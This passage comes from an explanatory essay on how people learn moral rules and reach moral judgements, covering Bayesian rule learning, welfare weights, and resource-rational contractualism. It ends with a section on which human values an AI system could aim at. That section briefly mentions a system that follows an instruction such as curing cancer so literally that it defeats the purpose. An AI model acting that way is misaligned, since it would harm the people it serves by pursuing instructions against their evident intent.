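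The calculation also depends on how adults choose what to comment on. May reports that recordings of conversations with children suggest they often hear only about what they should or shouldn't do themselves. Those are the right examples for learning narrow rules, but this selection may weaken the inference. Suppose nursery staff notice spills and breakages much more readily than they notice children standing by, so that nine in ten tellings-off would concern acts even under the broad rule. Four such examples in a row would then have a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%, under the broad rule and 100% under the narrow one. They would favour the narrow rule by only about 1.5 to 1. A boy who assumed that the staff picked examples evenly would be far too confident in the narrow rule.

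People do learn many broad rules. May observes that much everyday wrongdoing consists of omissions and foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. The theory allows for broad rules because one clear example can rule out a narrow one. If the staff scold a girl for leaving somebody else's book out in the rain, the boy has to give up the narrow rule, however many examples had supported it. But this explanation requires evidence that children hear enough such complaints, and May thinks the theory should explain broad rules as fully as narrow ones.

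*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, which is that people can ask what a rule is for, and a moral rule, unlike an arbitrary one, should still make sense when they do. If the nursery's rule is meant to make the toys last, letting a child watch a book get soaked looks like a loophole. The post gives the example of laws that let men but not women vote or own property. It is hard to think of a purpose for these rights that applies only to men. A learner who relied only on the size principle would learn whatever restriction the examples supported and have no reason to question it.

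### Which people a rule applies to

Rules can also cover only some people. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. Some psychologists explain such rules by a tribal bias, which leads children who notice a group to assume that its norms apply only within it. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether the size principle could explain them instead.

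Researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and learned that each was breaking a rule. They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The researchers varied the size of the group the four came from. If the rule applied to everybody, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all four violators to come from a group that made up 20% of the island, but unsurprising if that group made up 80%.

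The table compares the adults with a learner who starts out undecided and follows the size principle exactly. The last column gives the starting odds in favour of a rule for everybody that would have led the adults to their answers by the same calculation.

| Size of the group shown breaking the rule | Exact learner's confidence that the rule covers the other group | Adults who applied it to the other group | Starting odds needed |
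|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | about 2 to 1 |

The adults' answers changed in the predicted direction, and a tribal bias can't explain the change, because the two groups behaved identically in every version. Partington and colleagues also conclude that people lean towards rules that apply to everybody. But no single starting expectation fits all three rows. The group's size affected people much less than it would an exact learner. Differences between participants could explain some of this, and so could guessing, since about one in ten didn't apply the rule to another ribbon-wearer from the group they had seen breaking it.

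The researchers repeated the 20% and 80% versions with 120 children. When the group they had seen was the minority, those aged 7 and 8 confined the rule to it in 33% of usable trials, compared with 18% when it was the majority. Those aged 5 and 6 mostly applied the rule to everyone in both versions, although those who could state the rule showed some sensitivity to group size. If children followed the size principle from the start, the youngest should have done better. The principle may take time to develop, or young children may expect rules to be universal so strongly that four examples can't change their minds.

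A rule about ribbons is hardly a moral rule, and children may treat rules about harm differently. The experiment also varied who had to obey the rule, whereas the question in the Mbuti case was whom the rule protected.

### How much each person counts

People also protect others to different degrees. Most would do more for a sister than for a stranger, but they would do something for the stranger. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how a child could learn welfare weights by watching other people's choices. A welfare weight is how much one person's interests count in a decision relative to another's.

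They represent a person's values as a formula for scoring outcomes:

score = (1 − g) × own welfare + g × (a₁ × welfare of person 1 + a₂ × welfare of person 2 + …)

The number g, between 0 and 1, sets how much she cares about other people overall, and each a is the welfare weight she gives to one of them. The researchers call the formula recursive because it can contain copies of itself. For example, it can use her brother's score, which includes the people he cares about, in place of his welfare. She would then care a little about his friends for his sake.

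Learning a separate weight for everybody would be impractical, because twenty people have 380 weights for one another, and none of these would help with a twenty-first person. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore derive the weights from six principles: self, kin, one's own group, people with whom one exchanges favours, members of a wider cooperative community, and everyone. The value of g is 1 minus the weight on self. Another person's welfare weight is the sum of the weights on the principles that cover them, plus any special attachment to them.

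Suppose a boy watches a neighbour during a flood. Her boat can reach only one roof in time, so she must choose between saving her brother and saving three strangers. Each person saved gains 4 units of welfare, and her own welfare is the same either way. The boy considers two theories about her values equally likely. Both put a weight of 0.5 on self, so g is also 0.5.

| Theory | Weight on kin | Weight on everyone | Score for saving her brother | Score for saving the strangers | Chance she saves her brother |
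|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Impartial | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 20% |

Her brother counts as both kin and a person, so his welfare weight is 0.5 under either theory, and saving him scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.0. The strangers count only as people. The last column shows a probability, calculated from the difference between the two scores as 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)).

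She saves her brother, which was three times as likely if she puts family first, so the boy's confidence in that theory rises from 50% to 75%. If she had saved the strangers, it would have fallen to 33%. Her choice is informative because there were three strangers. With only one, both theories would have favoured her brother, and saving him would have raised the boy's confidence only to 56%.

The boy can now predict choices involving people he has never met. Before the flood, he would have given her a 40% chance of saving a cousin over three strangers, and now he would say 50%. But he may have misunderstood her reason. An impartial woman with a special attachment of 0.9 to this brother would also have had a 60% chance of saving him, and she wouldn't favour the cousin in the same way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues discuss this kind of ambiguity but leave it for later work.

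The model also lets the boy learn about people he has hardly watched. It assumes that people's weights vary around their group's average, and it estimates the individual weights and the averages together, which makes the inference hierarchical. If several villagers put family first, the boy will expect the next villager to do so too, until her own choices suggest otherwise.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference in a simulated society of 20 people divided into two groups. Each learner mostly saw the choices of relatives and members of its own group. It worked out their weights quickly but remained unsure about the other group. It also quickly identified who belonged to the wider cooperative community, but was slower and less accurate at detecting pairs who exchanged favours. In the published examples, the learner's inferences were based on between 500 and 2,000 observed decisions.

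These simulations gave the learner a lot of help. It already had the six principles, could see who was related to whom, and knew exactly how much each person stood to gain. It also interpreted choices with the same formula that had generated them. A real child has to guess at such things, for example whether a neighbour thought the strangers could swim. The size principle also requires some existing concepts, because a child can't compare a rule against causing damage with one against allowing it unless she already has the concept of causing something. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept that their choice of principles is a compromise, because a learner with too little built in generalises badly, while one with too much can't represent the values people really hold.

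### How learners choose their own weights

The boy can know that his neighbour puts family first without having to do the same. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners move their own weights towards those of the people they value. They call this external alignment. For each person, the learner squares the difference between that person's weights and his own, multiplies it by how much he values that person, and tries to minimise the total. The best value for any single weight is then the average of other people's weights, with each person counted in proportion to how much he values them. Suppose the boy values his mother three times as much as his neighbour. If his mother gives kin a weight of 0.2 and his neighbour gives them 0.4, he settles on 0.25.

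A small child may begin by valuing only his mother and copying the weights she puts on other people's interests. If she puts some weight on their group, he comes to value its other members too and includes their weights in an average with hers. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment to a caregiver ended up with nearly the caregiver's weights, while those with a weaker attachment ended up closer to their group's average. Learners could also copy an admired outsider, who could broaden their concern for others, as Martin Luther King might, or narrow it, as a demagogue might.

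Averaging can't produce concern for people whom nobody in the society values, so the researchers add internal alignment, in which learners adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. Suppose the boy gives every stranger a welfare weight of 0.1, then befriends a refugee and values her at 0.6. He still values the two other strangers he knows at 0.1, but he must choose a single weight for everyone. The weight that minimises the squared gaps from his feelings about these three people is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.27, so the friendship more than doubles the weight he gives to people he has never met.

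The principle that changes depends on who the new friend is. In the simulations, an attachment to someone in the learner's own group moved weight from kin to the group. An attachment to a cooperative outsider moved it to the wider cooperative community. If the outsider wasn't cooperative either, only the principle covering everyone could include her. Hatred of a particular person narrowed the learner's concern instead of widening it.

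### Moral change over generations

To study how a society's values might change, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had each generation of learners observe the one before. The first generation cared mainly about kin and their own group. In every generation, some learners formed an attachment to one randomly chosen person besides their caregiver. When 5% did so, values hardly changed. With 15%, the society became impartial after many generations, and with 25%, impartial principles predominated after three.

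Contact between the groups made a large difference. When learners were more likely to form attachments to people they often met, most of their new friends came from their own group. In that case, impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake the others, even with 25% forming attachments. When the researchers turned off internal alignment, values barely changed. An admired impartial figure could shift values within one generation, but the shift grew afterwards only if later generations also learned from that person, for instance through stories.

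In a simulation by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a society that began impartial stayed impartial even when people formed new attachments mainly within their own group. They call this a moral ratchet. It happens because loving a neighbour doesn't conflict with already valuing everyone. However, the simulation included only positive attachments. Since hatred narrowed the concern of individual learners, a society in which people often came to hate outsiders might well become less impartial.

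All these results come from simulations, so they show what would follow if people learned in this way. The nearest real case is the rapid change in American attitudes to gay people. May cites polls in which attitudes changed across a wide range of ages, ethnic groups and religious denominations, so generational turnover can explain only a small part of the change. He thinks a larger part came from people who learned that a child or friend they already loved was gay, and couldn't reconcile that love with their general views. This fits internal alignment much better than learning a rule from examples of violations. But a father whose daughter comes out could also treat her as an exception, love her less or live with the inconsistency. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge all these possibilities, and their model doesn't predict which he will choose.

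## Does moral judgement rest on one process or several?

The claim that moral judgement rests on several processes can mean three different things, and strong evidence for one may be no evidence for the others. The claim is appealing because people learn morality from the results of actions, from other people's scoldings and from their attachments to particular people.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

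The claim that people learn morality in more than one way is fairly secure. In a 2017 survey of the field, the psychologist Fiery Cushman and the philosophers Victor Kumar and Peter Railton described research that explained moral learning by reinforcement learning, Bayesian inference and abilities specialised for social life.

Another claim is that people have more than one procedure for reaching a verdict on an act. They might apply a rule, compare results or imagine what everyone affected would say. The remaining claim is that people value several things for their own sake, such as welfare, fairness and loyalty.

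None of these claims implies another. A driver may learn the rules of the road from a book, an instructor and a few near misses, but apply them all in the same way. A doctor who cares only about her patients' health may use two procedures, following a checklist when she is busy and thinking through each case when she isn't. A juror may weigh the values of mercy, fairness and public safety in a single calculation.

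The claim about verdicts matters most to a machine that learns from them. If people always judge in the same way, one observation model is enough. If they switch between procedures, the machine also has to work out which procedure produced each verdict. For example, a woman who condemns a lie because she has a rule against lying would have condemned it whatever was at stake, so her verdict carries little information about how much she values honesty.

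### From different verdicts to different procedures

The usual argument for several processes is that people's verdicts depend on different features in different cases, and no single known process responds to each feature in the cases where people do, so people must have more than one process.

Plenty of evidence supports the starting point. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, cite experiments in which verdicts depended on whether a harm was an act or an omission, intended or accidental, a means or a side effect, and on whether the agent touched the victim. Verdicts also depend on how many people benefit. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, found that verdicts shift with whether a dilemma draws attention to rules or to consequences, and with whether the person judging tends to rely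 on intuition or deliberation.

Moral judgements that respond to several features aren't yet evidence of several processes, because a single process can take all of those features into account. A doctor can add up points for fever, age and swollen glands on one chart, and the total will depend on all three. The same chart can also handle a feature that matters only in some cases, for example by counting age only for patients with a fever.

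A more telling test would disturb one process and leave another intact. If people follow rules quickly and calculate consequences slowly, for example, time pressure should make them calculate less. Wu, Ren and colleagues report in *Resource-rational moral judgment* that some experiments have found this effect, one found no effect, and one found the opposite.

Another weakness of the argument is that it covers only known processes, so it fails if somebody finds a single process that explains all the judgements. Whether something counts as a single process is also partly a matter of description. A pocket calculator that adds and multiplies, for example, could be described as running one process or two. The dispute is about facts only if the proposed procedures use different information, or if people can use one without the other. The best evidence for an extra procedure would therefore be judgements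 that depend on information the familiar procedures don't use.

### Judging by what people would agree to

Psychologists have mostly studied two kinds of procedure for making moral judgements, which they name after philosophical theories. Consequentialist procedures compare results, and deontological ones check whether an act breaks a rule or duty. In contractualism, another family of philosophical theories, an act is permissible if the people it affects would agree to it.

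Virtual bargaining is a psychological version of this idea. A person judges an act by simulating what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate. An office worker who wonders whether to take a granola bar from a colleague's desk can ask what she would say. Similarly, a doctor who operates on an unconscious patient presumes that the patient would agree.

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested for virtual bargaining with a story so unusual that people would have no ready answer. A rich stranger offers a man, Hank, money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the front door blue. The obvious rule is that only owners may alter their property. But if the offer were a million dollars, the neighbour might gladly accept a blue door for a share of the money.

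The researchers divided 360 people into six groups. For five groups, the stranger offered Hank a sum between $100 and $1 million, and for the sixth he threatened the life of Hank's son. Everyone considered ten kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing a house. They said whether each would be morally acceptable, and then how much Hank should give the neighbour if he went ahead. To price each kind of damage, the researchers asked another 100 people to estimate the least Hank would accept to let the stranger do it to Hank's own property.

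The researchers compared several accounts of how people might judge these cases:

| Account | Does a larger offer make the act more acceptable? | Does greater damage make it less acceptable? | What should Hank pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict property rule | No | No | No prediction |
| Rule that treats greater damage as a worse violation | No | Yes | No prediction |
| Greatest total benefit | Yes | Yes | Any amount, or half if the two men are about equally rich |
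| Hank's concern for his neighbour | Yes | Yes | Enough to cover the damage, up to the whole offer |
| Virtual bargaining | Yes | Yes | Enough to cover the damage, half the money, or all of it if the damage exceeds the offer |

"Half" appears under greatest total benefit because an extra dollar usually does more good for whoever has less. Levine and colleagues point out that this account has the awkward consequence that Hank should also share the money if the stranger gave it to him without mentioning the neighbour.

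Acceptance rose with the offer and fell with the damage, so neither kind of rule can explain the overall pattern. A given percentage increase in the price of the damage had about one and a half times the effect of the same increase in the offer. From this and later experiments, Levine and colleagues conclude that people sometimes imagine bargaining, and that rules or outcomes alone can't explain the results. They acknowledge that answers about payment would look much the same if people instead combined concern for the neighbour with a wish to do the most good, and they examined this possibility in a later experiment.

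The larger complication is that 59.7% of participants judged every case they saw unacceptable, as the strict property rule predicts, so the evidence for virtual bargaining comes from a minority. Because the researchers chose a story that was new to people, the experiment shows that some people can judge this way but not how often they do in ordinary life.

### How a bargain divides the gains

Simulating a negotiation requires an estimate of where a real one would end. Economists often use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which is the deal that makes the product of the two people's gains as large as possible. Each person's gain is what they get from the deal minus what they would have without it.

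Suppose the stranger offers Hank $1,000 to paint the door, and the neighbour would need $200 to make up for it. If Hank pays the neighbour s dollars, then:

product = (1,000 − s) × (s − 200)

| Payment to the neighbour | Hank's gain | Neighbour's gain | Sum of gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $800 | $0 | $800 | 0 |
| $400 | $600 | $200 | $800 | 120,000 |
| $600 | $400 | $400 | $800 | 160,000 |
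| $800 | $200 | $600 | $800 | 120,000 |

The best payment is $600, which leaves each of them $400 better off. The total gain in dollars is the same in every row, so somebody who cared only about that total would have no reason to prefer one payment over another. With an offer of $1 million, the same calculation gives the neighbour $500,100, which is practically half the offer. With an offer of $150, no payment could leave both men better off, so they would make no deal and Hank should leave the door alone.

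The product and the sum can also favour different divisions. Levine and colleagues imagine two people dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to the other. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest sum, $20. The largest product comes from giving them five each, which reduces the sum to $15. Most people would probably think the equal division fairer, and the person who would otherwise get nothing would certainly be more willing to accept it.

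Some decisions affect too many people for anyone to imagine a negotiation between them. A person deciding whether to litter or to vote may ask what would happen if everybody did the same, which psychologists call universalization. Suppose a lake can withstand five people using a powerful new fishing hook. If only three people want one, they can all use it safely, but if fifteen do, the fish will disappear. In an experiment published in 2020 with stories like this, adults found it less acceptable for one person to use the hook when many others wanted to, and children showed a comparable pattern. No established rule covered the hook, and one person using it was harmless in both cases, so judgements based only on that person's catch would have been the same.

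### Could a single process do all this?

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser proposed that people are born with a moral grammar, by analogy with Noam Chomsky's account of language. Just as speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing how to state the rule it breaks, people distinguish between the trolley cases without knowing how to explain why. On this account, the mind automatically analyses an act into causes, intentions and effects, then applies a few principles, such as a prohibition on harming someone as a means.

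Moral grammar is a serious rival to the view that moral judgement rests on several processes, because it can explain most of the features that seemed to require them. Intention, omission, physical contact and the difference between means and side effects would all be parts of one description of the act. The principles need not be innate, since people could also learn narrow rules of this kind from a few examples.

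The grammar explains Hank's case less well, because the stranger's offer changes neither what Hank does to the door nor whether he does it intentionally. Mikhail and Hauser could add a principle that permits acts the owner would consent to. But to apply it, people would have to work out whether this owner would consent for this much money, and virtual bargaining is a proposal about how they do that. The grammar could still be right about how people describe acts, but it wouldn't be the only process involved.

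The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein propose a simpler account, in which people compare every act with a mental template of somebody intentionally hurting a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the worse the act seems. This can explain many moral disagreements, because people differ about who is vulnerable and what hurts them. It may also cover acts that seem victimless, since the people who condemn those acts often think somebody is harmed.

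On the template account, a larger offer could make painting the door more acceptable because the neighbour would receive some of the money and so suffer less. But once Hank has covered the damage, the neighbour is no worse off than before, and the template gives no reason to hand over half of the million dollars. Gray and Schein could reply that keeping all the money would harm the neighbour, but only someone who already thought the neighbour deserved a share would see that as harm. The theory also needs a measure of perceived harm that doesn't depend on the verdict, because people sometimes condemn an act first and look for a victim afterwards.

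The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people inherit no mental equipment specialised for morality, and instead learn to comply with norms and enforce them through general-purpose processes that many other animals share. In her view, children also learn from the people around them how to discuss and reason about norms. This view is attractively simple, because the general processes exist anyway and culture can supply the rest. It also implies that cultures could differ in how people reach moral verdicts as well as in what they condemn.

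Heyes's view competes with the idea of an innate grammar, but it is compatible with adults having several procedures, since a culture could teach people to follow rules, count lives and imagine agreements. Levine and colleagues describe virtual bargaining as a mental ability combined with a cultural norm that makes it acceptable to judge this way. Their participants' answers don't show whether people elsewhere have the same norm.

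### One purpose and several methods

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues accept that people use several procedures but propose that most of them have the same purpose, which is to help people with conflicting interests find arrangements that leave everyone better off. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate each case together. This is rarely practical, so people approximate the agreement they would have reached, choosing methods based on how much effort they take and how accurate they are.

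They can save effort in two ways. They can imagine a negotiation or rely on an old one, and they can settle something more general than the case in front of them. Together these give nine methods:

| | Settles one case | Settles how much each person counts | Settles what people may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real negotiation | Two friends agree how to split a taxi fare | An employee complains that her boss undervalues her | Fishermen agree on limits for a shared fishery |
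| Imagined negotiation | Virtual bargaining | Asking whether a choice would make a friend feel undervalued | Universalization |
| Earlier agreement | Following a precedent | Cutting a cake so that each child's wishes count equally, as the family always does | Following a rule |

Levine and colleagues borrow the terms "model-based" for imagined negotiation and "model-free" for relying on earlier agreements. The meanings differ slightly here because the model represents a negotiation. A parent who predicts how much each child will enjoy each slice is using a model of consequences, but not a model of what the children would agree to.

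In this scheme, counting lives and obeying a rule against killing are both shortcuts for working out what people would agree to. They conflict in the footbridge case because both are only rough guides, and they can differ in unusual cases. Levine and colleagues think agreement explains some judgements better than the older view that moral rules are easy ways to approximate the greatest total welfare. For example, a promise binds even when breaking it would help one person slightly more than it would hurt the other, unless the person it was made to would release the promiser. A nursery teacher gives a pupil's interests great weight during the school day and much less during the holidays, which makes sense if he agreed to look after the children only at school.

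Choosing between methods means weighing accuracy against effort. Suppose that following a rule gives the right answer 90% of the time, while imagining a negotiation gives it 98% of the time but takes extra effort worth 2 points. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, the extra accuracy is worth 0.08 × 10, or 0.8 points, so the rule is better. If a wrong answer loses 100 points, the extra accuracy is worth 8 points, so the negotiation is better. The two methods are equally good when a wrong answer loses 25 points.

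People should therefore be more likely to abandon their shortcuts when the stakes are high or when a situation is unusual, because earlier agreements are a poor guide to unusual situations. Levine and colleagues also predict that self-interest can lead people to abandon a shortcut. If two coworkers want the same office and the usual rule gives it to the one who has worked there longer, the other has a motive to conclude that the case deserves fresh thought.

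The theory also offers an explanation for exceptions. In a coffee shop, most people would let a customer who got the wrong drink go straight back to the counter, but wouldn't let a customer in a hurry jump the queue. The two would benefit equally, but the queue exists to share out the waiting fairly, and the customer with the wrong drink has already waited.

People can also work backwards from a rule to the reasons for it. Suppose a traveller learns that villagers may take unlimited water from a nearby well but only one bucket a week from a distant one, unless they are ill or pregnant. She can infer that the distant well holds less water and that the villagers think its water is better, perhaps because it is cleaner, since this would explain why people would have agreed to such a rule. Levine and colleagues have yet to test how well people make such inferences.

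### Raising the stakes

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction about stakes on 200 people, with 50 in each of four conditions. Half read about a doctor with ten patients waiting in line, where the first in line was never the most seriously ill. The symptoms ranged from low to medium severity when the stakes were low, and from medium to high when the stakes were high. The other half read that a stranger had offered Hank $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to follow the obvious rule and how acceptable it would be to break it.

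| Action | Average rating, low stakes | Average rating, high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line (follows the rule) | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first (breaks the rule) | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away (follows the rule) | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Accept the stranger's offer (breaks the rule) | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four ratings moved in the predicted direction, though the fall from 6.4 to 5.9 was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test. In the high-stakes version of Hank's story, many participants also suggested giving the neighbours half the money, which is characteristic of bargaining. The payments suggested in the low-stakes version did not cluster at half.

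Wu and colleagues take these results as evidence that people switch methods, but the results also fit other explanations. Higher stakes can change the answer that a single method gives. The larger offer comes to $500,000 for each door instead of $5,000, so someone who always imagined a negotiation could be more confident that all ten neighbours would accept. Someone who always compared outcomes could reasonably think it worse to delay treatment for a severe illness than for a moderate one. A person might also have a rule that gives way once the consequences are bad enough, which philosophers call threshold deontology.

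*Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* reports that about a third of participants followed the rule when the stakes were low and bargained when they were high. Another third always followed the rule, and the rest always bargained. A model in which people bargained more when the stakes were lower failed to fit the data. So a population may use several procedures while most of its members use only one, at least for a given problem. A machine that fitted one observation model to everybody's verdicts would describe a person who bargains a little in every case, which none of the three groups did.

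The trolley cases seem to contradict the prediction about stakes, because most people refuse to push the man off the footbridge even though five lives are at stake. They may not be avoiding effort. An imagined negotiation could also end in refusal, since the man would hardly agree to his own death. People have other reasons to keep to a rule when the stakes are high. Refusing to sacrifice someone shows that a person can be trusted, and in road traffic or air-traffic control people need to know exactly what everyone else will do.

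### Disputes about the theory

In June 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory, some of which questioned its central claim that agreement unifies the methods. They pointed out that other moral theories can also make allowances for limited time and effort. If the purpose of morality is to produce the best consequences overall, rules save time and prevent mistakes, and imagining what a neighbour would accept is a convenient way to find out what is good for him. Even promises and property fit, because people can plan better when they can rely on both. The same approach would work if morality had several purposes. Experiments on stakes can't answer this objection, because they test whether people switch methods, not what the methods are for.

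*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism (2026)* questions whether people treat real or imagined negotiation as the standard that the other methods approximate. Levine and colleagues rank the methods this way, from effortful and accurate to easy and rough. But some people simply prefer one kind of judgement, and habitual verdicts persist and influence people even when they could think further. The third of participants who followed the rule whatever the stakes fit this description, though they may just have found the extra thought more effortful.

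Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory leaves out more than Levine and colleagues admit, and that rival theories can explain more than they allow. Many people think it wrong to torture a dog or to leave a ruined planet to people born in 200 years, but neither the dog nor those people can negotiate. Levine and colleagues had already conceded that the theory doesn't explain parents' duties to their children, or why people condemn some acts that affect nobody else. For duties to distant strangers, they suggested that people may extend agreements beyond the cases that justified them, or may want a reputation for generosity.

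The philosopher John Rawls imagined an agreement between people who don't know what position in society they will have. Such an agreement could cover future people if the negotiators didn't know when they would live. To cover dogs, the negotiators would also need to be unaware of their own species. But somebody must decide whom to include before the negotiation starts, and that decision is already a moral judgement.

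Bargaining power causes another difficulty. Suppose a worker with no other job can produce $200 a day, and the employer could make $80 a day by hiring someone else. The Nash solution maximises (200 − wage − 80) × wage, which gives a wage of $60. If the employer had no alternative either, the wage would be $100. Many people would call the lower wage exploitation, even though both sides gain from it. In *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, Mullen and Bauman (2026) argue that a full theory of moral judgement must also address whether the distribution of power is just. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar likewise think that unequal cases require principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest.

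Mullen and Bauman add that people are bad at imagining negotiations. They overestimate how fair their own position is and how readily others will agree with it, and even real negotiation doesn't fully correct this. Participants who judged Hank had nothing to gain, but Hank did, so he might too readily imagine his neighbour saying yes.

In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism (2026)*, Levine and her co-authors accept that the commentaries clarify the theory's limitations, and they revise it in response. Their concession about scope leaves room for other processes elsewhere in morality, because the theory would then cover only dealings between people who could bargain.

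### Experiments that could separate the views

To find out whether people switch methods, researchers could change how much a mistake would matter without changing the dilemma. Participants might decide whether an experimenter may keep another participant for ten extra minutes in return for a payment to be shared between them. Some would know that their decision had a one in two chance of taking effect, and others a one in a thousand chance. If people switch, the size of the payment should affect their verdicts much more when the decision is likely to take effect. If they always weigh harms against benefits, it should affect both groups about equally.

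Changing Hank's story could test whether people imagine bargaining. Suppose the stranger would be just as happy with another neighbour's door, and that neighbour would accept $250. Hank could threaten to go to the second neighbour, so the Nash payment to the first falls from $600 to $225, although the damage and the money on offer are the same. People who still say $600 are applying a standard of fairness that ignores bargaining power. In another version, each dollar could be worth twice as much to the neighbour as to Hank. The Nash payment would stay at $600, but giving the neighbour all $1,000 would produce the greatest total benefit.

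The possible purposes of moral judgement are harder to tell apart, because a rule of sharing gains might also have the best consequences in the long run. Experiments in which people learned from the outcomes of dilemmas suggest a test. Participants could learn over many rounds that one policy produces more total benefit but always leaves the same person worse off, while another produces less but benefits everyone. If the purpose of moral judgement is to increase total welfare, people should come to favour the first policy. If its purpose is to reach agreement, they should keep rejecting that policy until the winners compensate the person who loses.

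## Which values a moral judgement reveals, and when to trust it

If a machine could identify the mental process behind a moral judgement, it would still have to determine which values the judgement revealed, because people value things in several ways that often conflict. It would also have to determine how far to trust the judgement, since whole societies have sincerely approved of things like slavery.

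### Six things an agent could aim at

A woman asks an AI assistant to find a care home for her father. For years she has said it is wrong to put a parent in a home. The assistant could have any of six aims, and a different fact about her matters for each.

| Target | What the assistant tries to do | What matters in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exactly what she asks | She asked for a care home, so any care home will do |
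| Intentions | What she means by the request | She means a kind, affordable home near her |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | She has twice turned down chances to have him live with her |
| Ideal preferences | What she would want if she were informed and reasoned well | He would enjoy the company, which she doesn't know |
| Interests | What is good for her | She is exhausted and close to losing her job |
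| Values | What she, or her society, thinks right | She believes that children should look after their parents |

Her moral judgement is direct evidence only about her values. It may help the assistant guess her intentions, for example that she would like to hear about help at home first. It is evidence about her ideal preferences only if she would still hold the view after learning that her father is lonely. It reveals almost nothing about what is good for her.

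Each of the other targets has well-known faults. Following instructions to the letter can defeat their purpose, as in the example of the system told to cure cancer. Revealed preferences include addictions and spite, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want very little. Ideal preferences can still be cruel, since a well-informed person may want to hurt somebody. A person's interests leave out what she owes to others, since stealing may be in her interest.

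Values work better in these cases, because a moral view can take people's wishes into account while protecting others, including animals and people not yet born. But a machine can learn only what people believe is right, so the reliability of those beliefs matters more as the machine depends on them more.

### Four ways of valuing something

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin sorts human values by the psychology behind them. People choose some things over others. They have attitudes, such as desires and beliefs about what is good. Their brains store values for actions and outcomes, like the number that summed up the girl's experience of pushing on the slide, and people may be unaware of these stored values. People are also disposed to find certain things rewarding in the first place, and these dispositions make up a human reward function.

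A sincere moral judgement is excellent evidence of a person's attitude, because it expresses that attitude, but it is weaker evidence of what the person will choose. In the experiments by Maier and colleagues, people's choices shifted towards whichever strategy had been working, while their ratings of what was right hardly changed.

Judgements also carry some information about stored values. People who expected to be upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife objected more to sacrificing one person for many. But if a verdict is the sum of several systems' evaluations, a machine can't infer from the verdict alone how much each system contributed.

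The reward function is even harder to recover, because a stored value depends on experience as well as reward. After three pushes with a reward of −10 each, the girl on the slide valued pushing at −4.88. Another girl, after hundreds of pushes with a reward of −4.88 each, would have the same aversion and would presumably condemn pushing just as firmly.

### Would a high-scoring life be a good one?

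Butlin proposes testing any target set of values by asking whether a life that scored highly on a measure built from them would be good for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of separate goods. Butlin uses such a list as a rough check. It includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, knowledge, and achievement and excellence at work and play.

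He also warns that a measure is suspect if it gives a high score to life in the Experience Machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. Many philosophers think this would not be a good life.

The human reward function seems a promising target at first. Butlin defines it as an innate disposition to treat certain things as having value for the purpose of learning. It gives positive value to food, sex and some kinds of company, and negative value to injury and illness. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. The reward function is therefore more basic than a person's other values, which depend partly on where she grew up.

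If only real relationships provide high levels of social reward, a high-reward life would include good food, good company and little suffering. It might also include knowledge and achievement, since some researchers think that progress in learning is itself rewarding. That would help to explain why people explore and play for no other reward. A high-reward life could then contain most of the goods on the list.

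One of Butlin's three grounds for pessimism concerns the boundary between a learning agent and its surroundings. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward reaches the agent from outside. People receive no such signal from the world, so the brain has to work out how rewarding something is and generate its own. On one view, the real learning agent is therefore a part of the brain that receives this signal. An electrode that produced the signal would then be as rewarding as time with a friend, and a life of brain stimulation would score highly on a measure of reward. A designer could count only reward that came from real friends and real food, but he would then be correcting the measure with his own idea of a good life.

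Another reason is that nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same, any sufficiently pleasant life has high reward, including one in the Experience Machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or only one kind of reward.

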